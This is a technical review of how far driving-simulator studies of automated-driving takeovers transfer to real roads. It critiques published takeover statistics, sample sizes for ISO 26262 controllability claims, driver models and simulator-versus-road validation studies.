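Patel and Jung report ten timely takeovers that ended in a lane departure. In six of these, the driver misjudged the steering, so the probability of misjudgement in this group is 6/10 = 0.6. Patel and Jung invert this fraction to get 10/6 = 1.67, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1. They take this to mean that drivers are 1.67 times more likely to misjudge the situation when they take over in time. The calculation cannot show this because it does not compare timely takeovers with late ones.

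Patel and Jung's counts for late takeovers are impossible. They list two with a lane departure but eight with both a lane departure and a misjudgement, and the second number cannot be larger than the first. The correct formula would give 8/2 = 4 with these counts. The inverted formula gives 0.25, which looks plausible, and they conclude from it that misjudgement becomes much less likely when drivers take over late. Their data do not support this conclusion.

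They also calculate that false recognition has a probability of 2/2 = 1 when a late takeover ends in a lane departure. The division is correct, but engineers learn nothing new from it because the test measures recognition only by the late takeover. An eye tracker could have helped distinguish a driver who missed the warning from one who saw it and hesitated.

Finally, the stated total is 28 lane departures, but ten timely and two late takeovers with a lane departure add up to only 12. The other 16 may come from double counting. Adding every row in the table of results gives 10 + 6 + 2 + 8 + 2 = 28, but this counts misjudgements and false recognitions that are already included in the 12 departures. If the total was double counted, only 24% of the runs ended in a lane departure, not 56%.

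Alternatively, the total of 28 could be correct and the count of late departures wrong. There would then be 18 late departures, eight of them (44%) misjudgements. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the other 45 cases, so neither 24% nor 56% is a reliable failure rate.

### The 1.77-second limit and the missing number of drivers

Patel and Jung cite Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, for the limit of 1.77 seconds. This article reports the experiment with 26 drivers that also appears in Eriksson's thesis. The fastest takeover in that experiment took 1.975 seconds, so every takeover would count as misuse by Patel and Jung's criterion.

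The paper does not explain how the figure of 1.77 seconds was derived. The experiment is a poor basis for any strict limit because its drivers were under no time pressure and had been told to wait until they felt safe. They also had to press a button on a tablet in the centre console, which takes longer to reach than a button on the steering wheel.

It would be better to base the limit on the scenario itself. In cases 3 and 5, the car left its lane exactly 3.14 seconds after the request, although one driver had taken over just before then and the other had not. The car probably leaves the lane at that time if nobody corrects it, so a sensible limit would be 3.14 seconds minus the time needed to steer back.

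With a limit of 3 seconds, the takeovers in cases 1, 2 and 4 would have counted as timely and those in cases 3 and 5 as late. Both late takeovers and one of the three timely ones ended in a lane departure. Five cases are far too few to establish the limit, but they show that the classification depends strongly on it. Patel and Jung recommend testing other limits.

They also do not state how many people drove, so the 50 cases could come from 50 people or from one. Since the request always came at the same point, anyone who repeated the run could have learned when to press the button. Fifty runs by one driver would also be weak evidence of how other drivers perform, whatever the failure rate.

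CarMaker's TestManager can run the cases in sequence, apply pass/fail criteria and produce a report. Engineers use a checklist of ten questions to separate the function's behaviour from the driver's. They first check that the automation was active, that the car reached the missing markings, and that the warning and takeover request appeared, before assessing the takeover and the steering. If a warning fails to appear, they can exclude that run from the driver's results and investigate the function.

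The test was also meant to show how to evaluate measures against misuse, such as a clearer warning. Patel and Jung propose an accuracy score for this but do not report a value or compare different warnings. To test whether a new warning works, engineers would have to run the same scenario with the old and new versions, vary the moment of the request and the order of the versions, and compare the takeovers and lane departures.

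## What a sample of drivers can show about a function

Patel and Jung classified 22 of their 50 runs as controllable, but a carmaker needs to know what share of its customers would cope. Engineers can estimate that share from a sample of drivers, but how much they can claim depends on how many people drove, how often each drove, and how the engineers chose them.

### Controllability classes

ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sorts hazardous situations by the share of drivers or other people involved who can avoid harm:

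| Class | Description | Share who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Engineers combine the controllability class with the severity of possible injuries and the frequency of the driving situation to determine a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding. If a fault could kill someone in an everyday situation, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. Lower levels require less development work, so a carmaker saves work if the drivers in its test do well.

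The classes apply to drivers who are fit to drive, so they do not cover someone who has fallen asleep. ISO 26262 also covers malfunctions, such as a control unit that suddenly steers to one side. A function that loses its lane because the markings are missing has not malfunctioned in this sense, but the driver's task is much the same, and engineers can use the same kind of test.

### Twenty successes in twenty drives

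The usual test comes from the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), produced by the European car industry project RESPONSE 3. Engineers can prove controllability through an expert panel, a test with naive subjects (people with no special knowledge of the function) or a direct recommendation by the development team. In the test with naive subjects, as Galaske, Farid and Bengler describe it in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, twenty people take part and the function passes only if all of them meet criteria based on objective measurements. Twenty valid drives without a failure count as evidence that at least 85% of drivers would cope, which the Code accepts for class C2.

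The 85% follows from a short calculation. If the true share were 85%, the probability of 20 successes in a row would be

0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039

or 3.9%. Such a result would be so unlikely that engineers can reject 85%, and anything lower, with at least 95% confidence. Nineteen drivers would just be enough. With 20, the lowest share that the result does not rule out is 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%.

The 3.9% means that if engineers tested many functions that 15% of drivers cannot handle, about 4 in 100 of those functions would pass. It is not the probability that fewer than 85% of drivers can handle the function being tested.

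The rule is also more lenient than the class it supports, since C2 starts at 90%. A function just below 90% belongs in C3 but would pass the test about 12% of the time.

RESPONSE 3 wrote its Code for systems that leave the driver responsible. In *Human–Vehicle Integration in the Code of Practice for Automated Driving* (2020), Wolter, Caccia Dominioni and colleagues consider that Code no longer appropriate from level 3 upwards. The European project L3Pilot therefore produced a successor for levels 3 and 4. In *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2021), Cao, Griffon and colleagues present it as a checklist of 155 main questions. One is whether engineers can sign off controllability on the basis of expert assessments or customer clinics (trials with potential buyers). The published edition gives no minimum number of drivers, although Wolter and colleagues mention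 that accepted criteria for this number exist. The follow-up project Hi-Drive planned to present its own version on 24 October 2025, according to CCAM's *Join the Hi-Drive Topical Webinars Series* (2025).

### The cost of stronger claims

To show with 95% confidence that at least a share p of drivers can cope, engineers need n drivers without a failure, where

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

If one driver fails, the test needs more people to support the same claim. The last column gives the chance that a very good function, which 99% of drivers can control, would pass without a failure:

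| Share to be shown | Drivers, no failure | Drivers, one failure | Chance that a 99% function passes without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 83% |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 5% |

A carmaker would have to recruit 299 people to prove C1 for a single scenario. Testing them for an hour each would take more than seven working weeks, and a function that only just meets the C1 requirement would almost certainly fail. Galaske and colleagues regard 90% as the most that such tests can realistically prove, and note that the number of situations to test multiplies when several assistance systems interact.

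Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, suggest that the 5% risk of admitting an unsafe system that comes with 95% confidence could be too high, and that 1% or 0.1% might be better. At a 1% risk, the test for a share of 90% needs 44 drivers instead of 29, and the test for 99% needs 459.

The Code counts only valid drives, so somebody has to decide which drives are valid, and even one such decision can invalidate the calculation. Suppose the true share is 85%. If the engineers rule the first failure invalid, perhaps because the driver seemed confused, and invite a replacement, the chance of passing rises from 3.9% to 15.5%. They should therefore write down the acceptable reasons for excluding a drive before the first driver arrives.

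Repeating the whole test has a similar effect. If a team tries five versions of a warning on five new groups of 20, and the true share stays at 85% for every version, there is an 18% chance that at least one version will pass. The team can guard against this by testing the chosen version again on new people.

Expert panels seem to be a cheaper option. Galaske and colleagues tested their use in a fixed simulator at BMW, where 19 employees with experience of controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance drove through the same critical situations. In one type of situation, the steering pulled to the right on a straight road. In another, the drivers had to take over and brake for an obstacle while doing a search task on the car's display. Everyone rated how disturbing each situation was.

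The experts' ratings were about as scattered as those of the other drivers, with a significant difference in scatter in only one of eight situations, so they gave no grounds for using a smaller panel. The experts' median rating was more critical in all eight situations, significantly so in three, which could make an expert panel useful for rejecting bad designs early. However, such a panel does not show what percentage of drivers would cope, and experts cannot simply replace the 20 naive drivers, because many experts have had advanced driver training.

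### Repeated drives and unrepresentative drivers

The calculation assumes that the drives are independent, but repeated drives by the same person are not. Suppose 85% of drivers always manage a certain takeover and 15% never do. If five people each drive four times, the test again has 20 drives, but all of them will succeed if all five people can manage the takeover. The probability of that is 0.85⁵, or 44%, compared with 3.9% for 20 independent drives.

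Real drivers vary from one drive to the next, so repeated drives by the same person add some information. For averages, a common approximation of the equivalent number of independent drives is the total number of drives divided by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of drives per person and ρ is the correlation between two drives by the same person. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 people took over nine times each, for a total of 513 takeovers. If the correlation were 0.3, these would give about as much information about an average as 151 independent takeovers.

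Repetition suited their experiment, which compared three traffic densities and three levels of mental load, because such comparisons are more precise when the same person experiences every condition. They balanced the order of the conditions, gave everyone ten minutes of practice and varied the moment of the request. In a controllability test, however, the first drive is often the most informative, because a customer may meet the failure only once and without practice.

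The choice of participants matters just as much. In principle, anyone with a driving licence could buy the car, and Westerhuis and colleagues list age, experience, knowledge of assistance systems, and perceptual and motor abilities among the differences that a test should consider. Convenience samples rarely cover this range. The less experienced group in the BMW study came from around the company's own development centre, had an average age of 33 and was 10% female. This group was adequate for a comparison with experts, but it would be a poor basis for estimating percentages for all customers, and the 22 professional drivers at Kempten would be even less suitable for that purpose.

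In an invented example, 70% of a carmaker's customers are practised drivers, of whom 98% can cope with a failure. The other 30% have less practice, and 80% of them can cope, so the overall figure is 92.6%. Everyone would cope in 21% of random samples of 20 customers, but in 67% of samples of 20 practised drivers. Recruiting more practised drivers would not remove this error, and would only make the engineers more confident in an estimate close to 98% when the correct figure is 92.6%.

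Volunteers may differ from customers in less visible ways too. People who enjoy new technology are more likely to sign up, and those prone to simulator sickness are more likely to drop out. Engineers can set quotas for age, sex and experience, but not for traits they have not measured. One cautious option is to recruit mainly drivers who are likely to struggle. If they all cope, other drivers probably will too, though Westerhuis and colleagues note that it is difficult to define a low-skilled driver.

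### Rare failures

If no driver in a sample of n fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that no more than one driver in 10,000 would fail, engineers would need to test about 30,000 drivers without a failure.

Even a low failure rate among drivers matters once a function is on sale. If each of 100,000 cars surprises its driver once a year and 99% of the drivers cope, 1,000 a year do not. The simulator sample doesn't show how often the surprise occurs, because the engineers trigger it on purpose. They have to estimate that frequency from road data or from tests of the function itself.

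### Driver models fitted to simulator data

Engineers can fit a driver model to data from the people they have tested, instead of recruiting 30,000 people. They then run the model through thousands of simulated cases with different speeds, distances and reaction times.

UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 lane keeping on motorways, contains two models of a competent and careful person who is already driving, not taking over. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models separate preventable situations, in which the function has to avoid a crash, from unpreventable ones.

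One of the models brakes in fixed stages. When another car cuts in, it uses these values:

| Stage | Value | Origin according to the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The other car leaves its normal path | 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | Japanese research |
| The driver recognises the risk | 0.4 s | Driving simulator data from Japan |
| The gap counts as dangerous | Time to collision below 2 s | UN guidelines on warning signals |
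| The driver starts to brake | 0.75 s later | Common data in Japan |
| Braking reaches full strength | 0.6 s later, at 0.774 g | Experiments in Japan and by NHTSA |

The regulation thus attributes only the 0.4 seconds to a simulator. If drivers in that simulator recognised the risk 0.2 seconds later than they would on the road, the model driver is too slow. When the car is travelling 36 km/h faster than the one cutting in, the gap would then shrink by 11.5 m before the model driver brakes, but by only 9.5 m before a real careful driver does. Some crashes that a careful driver could have avoided would count as unpreventable, and the function would not have to avoid them.

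The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, rates how dangerous a situation is and can brake gently before it becomes critical. Researchers ran both models through 38 near-crashes from American roads in which another car had cut in. One model generally braked later than the drivers did, and the other braked much earlier. Near-crashes are a demanding comparison because they include only drivers who reacted in time. Even so, the result shows that a model with plausible values can react quite unlike people.

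A newer model deals with the takeover itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, represent the first seconds after a handover with three human limitations. The model driver misjudges distances, by more when the other vehicle is further away. It also acts only after a delay, and it tries to avoid objects that are rapidly getting closer. For this last tendency, the model subtracts a penalty from the driver's reward:

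c·tanh(1/τ)

Here τ is the estimated time until the car reaches the object, and c describes how strongly the driver dislikes the approach. At τ = 5 seconds the penalty is 0.20·c, and at 2 seconds it is 0.46·c.

The model learned to steer and brake by trial and error in MetaDrive, a driving simulator for software. During a takeover, the computer tracks many combinations of the human limitations and gives more weight to those that best match what the person has just done. In a vehicle-in-the-loop study with 41 people, this adaptive model detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions that did not adapt. Its estimates also changed along with the drivers' eye movements, which suggests that they capture something about the drivers' attention.

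Sun and colleagues want their model to help a car recognise a bad takeover in time. Engineers could also use such a model to generate artificial drivers for a controllability test, but the number of artificial drivers would be a poor guide to how reliable the result is. If all 41 people in a study cope, the study supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that at least about 93% of drivers would cope. A million runs of a model fitted to those 41 people would add only the model's assumptions about drivers outside the study.

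Those assumptions matter most for the slowest drivers. Suppose engineers fit a log-normal distribution, a common choice for reaction times, to the takeover times of 41 drivers and get a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of the logarithm of 0.4. The model then predicts that 0.5% of drivers need more than 7 seconds. If the true standard deviation is 0.45, a common error with a sample of 41, the share is 1.1%.

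Any difference between the simulator and the road also carries over into the model. If drivers in a real car took 20% longer, the median would be 3 seconds, and 1.7% would need more than 7 seconds, over three times as many as predicted. Engineers could not discover this by checking the model against the simulator. When researchers fitted another driver model to a simulator study and replayed the same scenario, the model crashed about as often as the participants had. This shows that the model can reproduce the study's results, but engineers would need to measure takeovers in real cars to find out whether those results hold on the road.

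## Whether drivers behave as they do on the road

The sample calculations and driver models described so far are useful only if people drive in a simulator much as they would on the road. Researchers seldom check this directly. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019), in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, found only 44 studies comparing driving in a simulator with driving on the road. According to *Portobello* (2024), these studies span four decades and make up less than 0.25% of the simulator research that Wynne and colleagues surveyed.

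The simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the 44 studies, and neither in a third. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid. The comparisons covered measures of manual driving, such as average speed, variation in speed, lane position and driving errors, so the review offers little guidance on takeovers.

Even the figure of one half may be too high. Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing driving simulator validity*, searched the literature again and found that most researchers had declared a simulator valid because a statistical test showed no significant difference from the road. But a small study can easily miss a real difference. If takeover times have a standard deviation of 1 second and drivers are half a second slower in the simulator, a study with 12 people in each setting would miss the difference almost four times out of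 five.

Himmels, Weigl and colleagues recommend Bayes factors or equivalence tests instead. In an equivalence test, researchers first set the largest difference they would tolerate, then accept the simulator only if the data rule out a larger one. Such a test needs far more people. With the same spread of takeover times and a tolerance of 0.3 seconds, a study would need about 190 people in each setting for an 80% chance of passing, even if drivers behaved identically in both.

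### Whether good simulator drivers are good road drivers

A simulator can reproduce drivers' average behaviour without showing which drivers will make mistakes on the road. Groeger and Murphy (2020), in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, had 30 people drive for about half an hour in each of three settings: on Irish roads, in a full-size car surrounded by screens, and at a desktop simulator running the same software. On the road, a professional assessor sat in the car and counted errors by the rules of the Irish driving test.

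Drivers who did well in the desktop simulator tended to do well in the full-size one, with a correlation of 0.63. Their simulator scores were almost unrelated to their errors on the road, with correlations of 0.05 for the desktop simulator and 0.11 for the full-size one. Eleven drivers made at least one dangerous error on the road, but they did not score significantly worse than the others in either simulator.

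With only 30 people, the true correlation for the full-size simulator could still be as high as about 0.45. The assessor also counted faults such as poor use of mirrors and slow progress, while the simulators recorded speed, lane position and reaction times, so a close match was unlikely. *Older adult driving performance assessed under simulated and on-road conditions* (2024) similarly concludes that, for healthy older drivers, simulated driving is useful for studying perception and thinking but is not a clear proxy for driving on the road.

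These results are compatible with the more favourable half of the studies in Wynne and colleagues' review, because a simulator can reproduce the average effect of a warning without ranking individual drivers correctly. Engineers need the average effects to compare two warnings, but they need the correct ranking to know which customers will struggle. Groeger and Murphy found no evidence that the simulator provides that ranking.

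### Takeovers in a simulator and in a Tesla

Eriksson directly compared takeover times in a simulator and on the road. The simulator times came from the experiment with 26 people in the Jaguar-based simulator at Southampton. For the road times, twelve other people drove a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

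A tablet beside the Tesla's instruments showed the same kind of requests as the simulator and played similar voice messages. An experimenter in the back seat triggered requests as often as in the simulator, asking the driver to take over or to hand control back to the function. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat. As in the simulator, the drivers were told to respond only when they felt safe. Eriksson read the response times from a video of the Tesla's instruments.

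| | Simulator | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over, median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Taking over, fastest to slowest | 1.97 to 25.75 s | 1.21 to 15.41 s |
| Handing over, median | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| Handing over, fastest to slowest | 2.82 to 23.88 s | 1.33 to 25.16 s |

Takeovers in the simulator took 48% longer. At the motorway limit of 70 mph, a car travels 46 m in the extra 1.48 seconds.

Eriksson tested both differences with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of the times instead of their averages. Both were significant, with Z values of −10.4 for taking over and −6.1 for handing over. According to the thesis, he first calculated one median per person, but with 12 people in one group and 26 in the other, this test cannot give a Z value beyond about ±4.9. The tests must have treated every takeover as independent, although each person contributed about a dozen, so the results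 are less certain than the Z values imply. The gap in takeover times is probably still real because it is so large.

Ratings of workload did not differ significantly between the settings. With so few people, that is weak evidence that the workload was equal.

### What the correlation of sorted times means

Eriksson concludes that the simulator lacks absolute validity but has strong relative validity. His main evidence is that times in the simulator and the Tesla correlated at 0.97 for taking over control and 0.96 for handing it over.

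Nobody drove in both settings, so Eriksson matched each Tesla driver with a simulator driver of the same sex and similar age and experience. He randomly removed observations until both members of each pair had the same number. He then pooled the times within each setting and sorted them from shortest to longest. The correlation therefore pairs the shortest simulator time with the shortest Tesla time, and so on up to the longest, regardless of which drivers produced them.

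Sorting two lists separately creates a high correlation between them almost by itself. In an invented example, five simulator drivers take 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 seconds, and their matched partners on the road take 7, 4, 3.5, 3 and 2 seconds. The correlation between partners is −0.82, because slower simulator drivers have faster partners. Sorting each list raises the correlation to over 0.99.

A high correlation between sorted times shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, here with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. This suggests that the slow responses are not unique to the simulator. But the correlation does not show that the times are equal, or that the same kind of driver is slow in both settings.

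To establish relative validity, researchers have to compare at least two conditions in both settings. Eriksson studied the effect of reading a magazine only in the simulator. The only comparison available in both settings is between taking over and handing over control. The median time for taking over was 0.36 seconds longer than for handing over in the simulator, but 0.10 seconds shorter in the Tesla. These differences are small, and they do not support the claim of relative validity.

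The slower takeovers in the simulator also have several possible explanations. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen in the centre console, whereas Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel. All the Tesla drivers had taken extra driver training and had used driver assistance before. Eriksson acknowledges these differences but attributes most of the gap to the driving environment, because earlier researchers had found gaps of a similar size. Those researchers had studied people operating in-car devices, so their results don't establish why the simulator takeovers were slower.

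If drivers always respond more slowly in a simulator than on the road, a time budget based on simulator data will give them extra time. Engineers cannot count on that margin, because the difference in response times might have been much smaller with a button on the steering wheel.

### What the meta-analysis can show about real cars

The largest collection of takeover times contains very few from real cars. Of the 129 studies that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, only five used one. The researchers put these in the same category as 40 studies with moving simulators:

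| Setting | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Desktop simulator or computer monitors | 2.67 s |
| Real cabin, or a view wider than 120° | 2.84 s |
| Moving simulator or real car | 2.57 s |

The type of simulator did not significantly predict takeover time once the analysis accounted for urgency, other tasks and similar factors. This suggests that an expensive simulator does not, by itself, produce different takeover times from a cheap one. The result is weak evidence about real cars, because the five real-car studies were among 45 in their category and hardly affected its average. Zhang and colleagues warn that takeover times from simulators may not match those on real roads, although the direction of an effect may still be right.

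Liang and colleagues make a rougher comparison between the meta-analysis's overall average of 2.72 seconds and an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. But the drivers and situations probably differed as much as the settings. Google's average of 0.84 seconds, for example, came from professional test drivers responding to failures of its prototypes. An ordinary customer who was reading a magazine would be unlikely to react as quickly, even in a real car.

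### Reactions and planned manoeuvres

Drivers' reactions to a sudden event seem to transfer better from the simulator to the road than manoeuvres they have to plan. In *Mind the Gap*, Rebling, Alphan and Nenninger (2026) had 25 people drive in CARLA through traffic situations rebuilt from exiD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones recorded above German motorways.

When another car cut in, the participants braked realistically in 89% of cases. Simple lane changes also resembled the recorded ones. In strategic manoeuvres, which depend on a decision made in advance, participants acted 27 frames too early on average, which would be just over a second at 25 frames per second. In 26% of cases, they did not carry out the manoeuvre at all.

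Rebling and colleagues blame much of this on the simulator's restricted field of view and lack of a rear view. This is plausible, because drivers can see through the windscreen when a car cuts in ahead of them, but they need to know what is behind them before planning a lane change. Missing mirrors would also affect takeovers that require a lane change.

The researchers compared the lane changes using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one path in time until it best fits another. Two lane changes can therefore match closely even if one starts noticeably later. For the cut-ins, they also report a silhouette score of 0.62, which measures how clearly the cases fall into groups, not how well the simulator agrees with the road. The drone recordings show only how one driver handled each situation, so a participant who responds differently may still be driving realistically.

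Rebling and colleagues conclude that CARLA is already effective for validating time-critical reactive systems in their simulator. Their evidence does not extend to takeovers, because their participants were already driving when another car cut in, while a level 3 driver may first have to look up from a phone.

### Takeovers in everyday driving

Drivers accompanied by an experimenter may not behave as they do alone. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, therefore collected 16,446 takeovers from the everyday journeys of 364 drivers using level 2 functions. The recordings came from openpilot, open-source driving software that either controlled the car or recorded the manufacturer's function in use. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following the car ahead, and left out turns,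 lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the function switched off. Often no request had prompted the driver, so there was no takeover time in the usual sense. A simulator study that times drivers from a request measures how quickly they respond to it, but not whether they would have noticed the problem themselves. Simulators in which only a button switches the function off, such as Eriksson's, rule out the most common pattern on the road.

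Wang and Zhou also looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the function switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the function switched off.

This does not mean that the takeovers made matters worse, because time to collision keeps falling until the driver has braked hard enough. If a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 6 seconds, and a second later, at the same closing speed, it is 5 seconds. A simulator study that stops recording at the takeover can therefore miss the most dangerous moment.

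The dataset includes no simulator drives, and people who contribute openpilot recordings may be unusually interested in the technology. Engineers could still compare a simulator with it by recreating some of the closing situations, letting people take over without a request, and checking whether they brake as early and as hard as drivers did on the road.

Wang and Zhou's model may help explain why braking for a car that cuts in transfers fairly well from simulator to road. It describes drivers' braking after a takeover as a response to looming, the closing speed relative to the remaining distance. Given the actual movements of the car ahead, the model typically predicted the gap to that car to within 1.34 m over five seconds. Drivers see looming mainly as the growing image of the car ahead, which even a simple screen can show.

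### Why drivers behave differently

The most obvious difference is that nobody can get hurt in a simulator. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects drivers. Twenty-eight people drove a Citroën C3 around a private circuit. While they were holding 60 km/h, a one-metre gym ball suddenly crossed in front of them. A few weeks later, they met the same ball in a simulated C3 on a large moving platform. The researchers presented the sessions as unrelated studies to preserve the surprise. They also tested 13 other people only in the simulator.

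In the real car, the ball raised the drivers' heart rate by about five beats a minute and their breathing rate by about two breaths a minute. These stress reactions did not occur in the simulator, where drivers braked about 20% more often than in the real car. A soft ball is a fairly mild threat, so the difference could be greater with a lorry.

People who drove both the simulator and the real car rated the simulator higher on several scales of a presence questionnaire, so asking them how real the experience felt would not have revealed the problem.

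The lack of danger affects drivers in different ways. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) cites research in which some drivers drove more aggressively in a simulator because they reasoned that nobody would be injured. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a low sense of risk could also discourage people from taking over quickly when asked.

Drivers generally respond faster to a takeover request when they expect it. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers' second takeover was 1.00 second faster than their first. They were also 0.54 seconds faster when they could anticipate the request, though at most five studies support that figure. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in several conditions, so many published averages include takeovers by people who had just practised.

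Expectation affects tests in real cars too. In Gemonet and colleagues' study, drivers braked harder the second time the ball appeared, both on the circuit and in the simulator. Short sessions also leave little time for boredom, tiredness or misplaced trust to build up. Zhang and colleagues could not estimate how time spent in automated driving affects takeovers, because researchers often had not reported that time.

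Feeling no danger in a simulator may delay a driver's response to a takeover request by a second, and expecting the request may speed it up by the same amount, so the two effects can cancel out. A simulator that gives the same average takeover time as a real car could therefore stop matching it when each driver receives only one unexpected request.

Weak motion cues make it harder to judge how strongly the car is braking. In *Replicating Test Track Protocols in a Simulator*, Brown, Marshall and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Hoffman, Lee and colleagues compared last-minute braking on a test track and in a moving simulator. The general patterns agreed, but braking differed systematically throughout. Drivers in the simulator also failed to distinguish properly between instructions to brake normally and to brake hard. Hoffman and colleagues blamed the limits of the simulator's picture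 and motion.

### Which measures transfer best and worst

Speed on an easy stretch of road is among the measures that transfer best. Before the ball appeared, Gemonet and colleagues' drivers kept to the required speed equally well in both settings. Groeger and Murphy describe an earlier review by Mullen and colleagues in which only six of 33 validation studies showed absolute validity, and three of those six concerned speed.

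Drivers' responses to a warning can also transfer if researchers reproduce the event carefully. Two American studies had disagreed about which collision warnings help drivers. On a test track, only tightening the seat belt helped, whereas in a simulator, sound combined with a visual display helped too. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the track test in a simulator with one of the largest motion systems in the world. While the driver looked away to read numbers, the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary vehicle.

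The warning came at an average time to collision of 2.06 seconds on the track and 2.12 seconds in the simulator, which mainly shows that the researchers staged the event correctly. When drivers stopped looking away depended more on the drivers themselves. The average time to collision at that moment was 1.03 seconds on the track. In the simulator, it was 1.16 seconds when researchers judged gaze from video, but 0.44 seconds according to an eye tracker. The two simulator values differ from each other by more than either differs from the track value.

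Brown and colleagues also excluded 20 of their 56 participants, mostly because they were too far behind the car ahead or were not looking away when the event began. The close match therefore applies only to participants who behaved as the scenario required.

An effect measured in a simulator often has the same direction on the road, even if its size differs. *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator* describes a test of an assistant that helps drivers catch a series of green lights. The assistant reduced speeding and fuel consumption both in the simulator and in real traffic, but less in real traffic.

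Lane keeping transfers less well from the simulator to the road. In a study by Gemonet and colleagues, drivers turned the wheel more in the simulator, even when the road was clear. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road. A lane departure function that responded to every departure would therefore intervene about 2.5 times as often in the simulator, and engineers might overestimate how much it would annoy drivers on the road.

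Planned manoeuvres, stress reactions and the ranking of individual drivers have transferred worst from simulator to road in these comparisons. Exact takeover times are also unreliable. *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* (2026) describes a model fitted partly to eight professional truck drivers in a simulator, but states that no driving simulator achieves the absolute validity such fitting needs. That claim is too strong for a single measure such as speed, but it is a good reason to fit the model to recordings from real traffic as well, as the researchers did.

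## Whether a function is judged the same in the simulator and in the car

Engineers who tune a steering function rely heavily on test drivers' opinions of whether it pulls too hard, lets go too early or feels safe. These ratings need to be compared separately from steering behaviour, because either can differ between the simulator and the car while the other stays the same. Wei and colleagues compared the ratings given by the 22 professional drivers at Kempten and concluded that most of them had absolute validity.

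### The Kempten comparison

The drivers were all men, with a median age of 33. On a straight section of the proving ground, they tested lane departure avoidance at 90 km/h by letting the car drift towards the marking and by changing lanes. They tested lane keeping assist at 100 km/h by letting it hold the car in the middle of the lane. They repeated the manoeuvres five times with each function and then rated the function. Afterwards they did the same in the simulator, where the functions' own code ran in CarMaker.

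The questionnaire had three main criteria: interaction with the driver, perceived safety and functional performance. Each included more detailed criteria, such as the strength of the intervention, the sideways jerk and how smoothly the function handed back control. A rating of 10 meant optimal, and a minus sign showed the direction of the fault, so for strength, 1 meant too weak and −1 too strong. Wei and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to 19 to remove the minus signs.

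They compared each driver's two ratings with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether increases or decreases predominate. They also calculated an effect size,

r = |z| / √n

where z is the standardised test result and n the number of pairs. Values of r around 0.1 count as small, 0.3 as medium and above 0.5 as large.

Across all ratings, the car and the simulator did not differ significantly (p = 0.1687), and the effect size was only 0.0573. None of the main criteria differed significantly for either function, but three detailed criteria did. In the simulator, drivers found the interventions of lane departure avoidance weaker and easier to override, and they found lane keeping assist more reproducible, meaning that it behaved more consistently from one run to the next.

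Lane keeping assist may have seemed more reproducible in the simulator because the simulated road lacked the real track's sideways slope, so the function had no downhill drift to correct. Seven drivers commented on reproducibility after driving the car, and six of their comments described interventions that differed between the left and right sides of the lane. The drivers disagreed about which side had the stronger interventions, possibly because they could test the car in either direction along the track.

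For both functions, drivers also felt less sideways jerk in the simulator than in the car, probably because of the motion settings. The difference was not statistically significant, but its effect size was medium.

At the end, the drivers rated from 1 to 5 whether they had recognised the functions' characteristics in the simulator and whether they could imagine moving development there. The median was 4 on both questions for both functions, and over 68% of drivers chose 4 or 5. One driver gave lane keeping assist a 2 on both questions. In 16 of the 64 comments, drivers explicitly called the simulator practical, at least for early design. These answers show that professionals would accept the method, but not that a function tuned in the simulator would feel right in a car.

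### What the significance tests could detect

Wei and colleagues base their claim of absolute validity mainly on finding no significant differences, but a small study can easily miss real differences. With their 22 pairs and 10% significance level, the effect size r has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant. An r of 0.3, a medium effect, would therefore count as "no significant difference" even if the effect were real.

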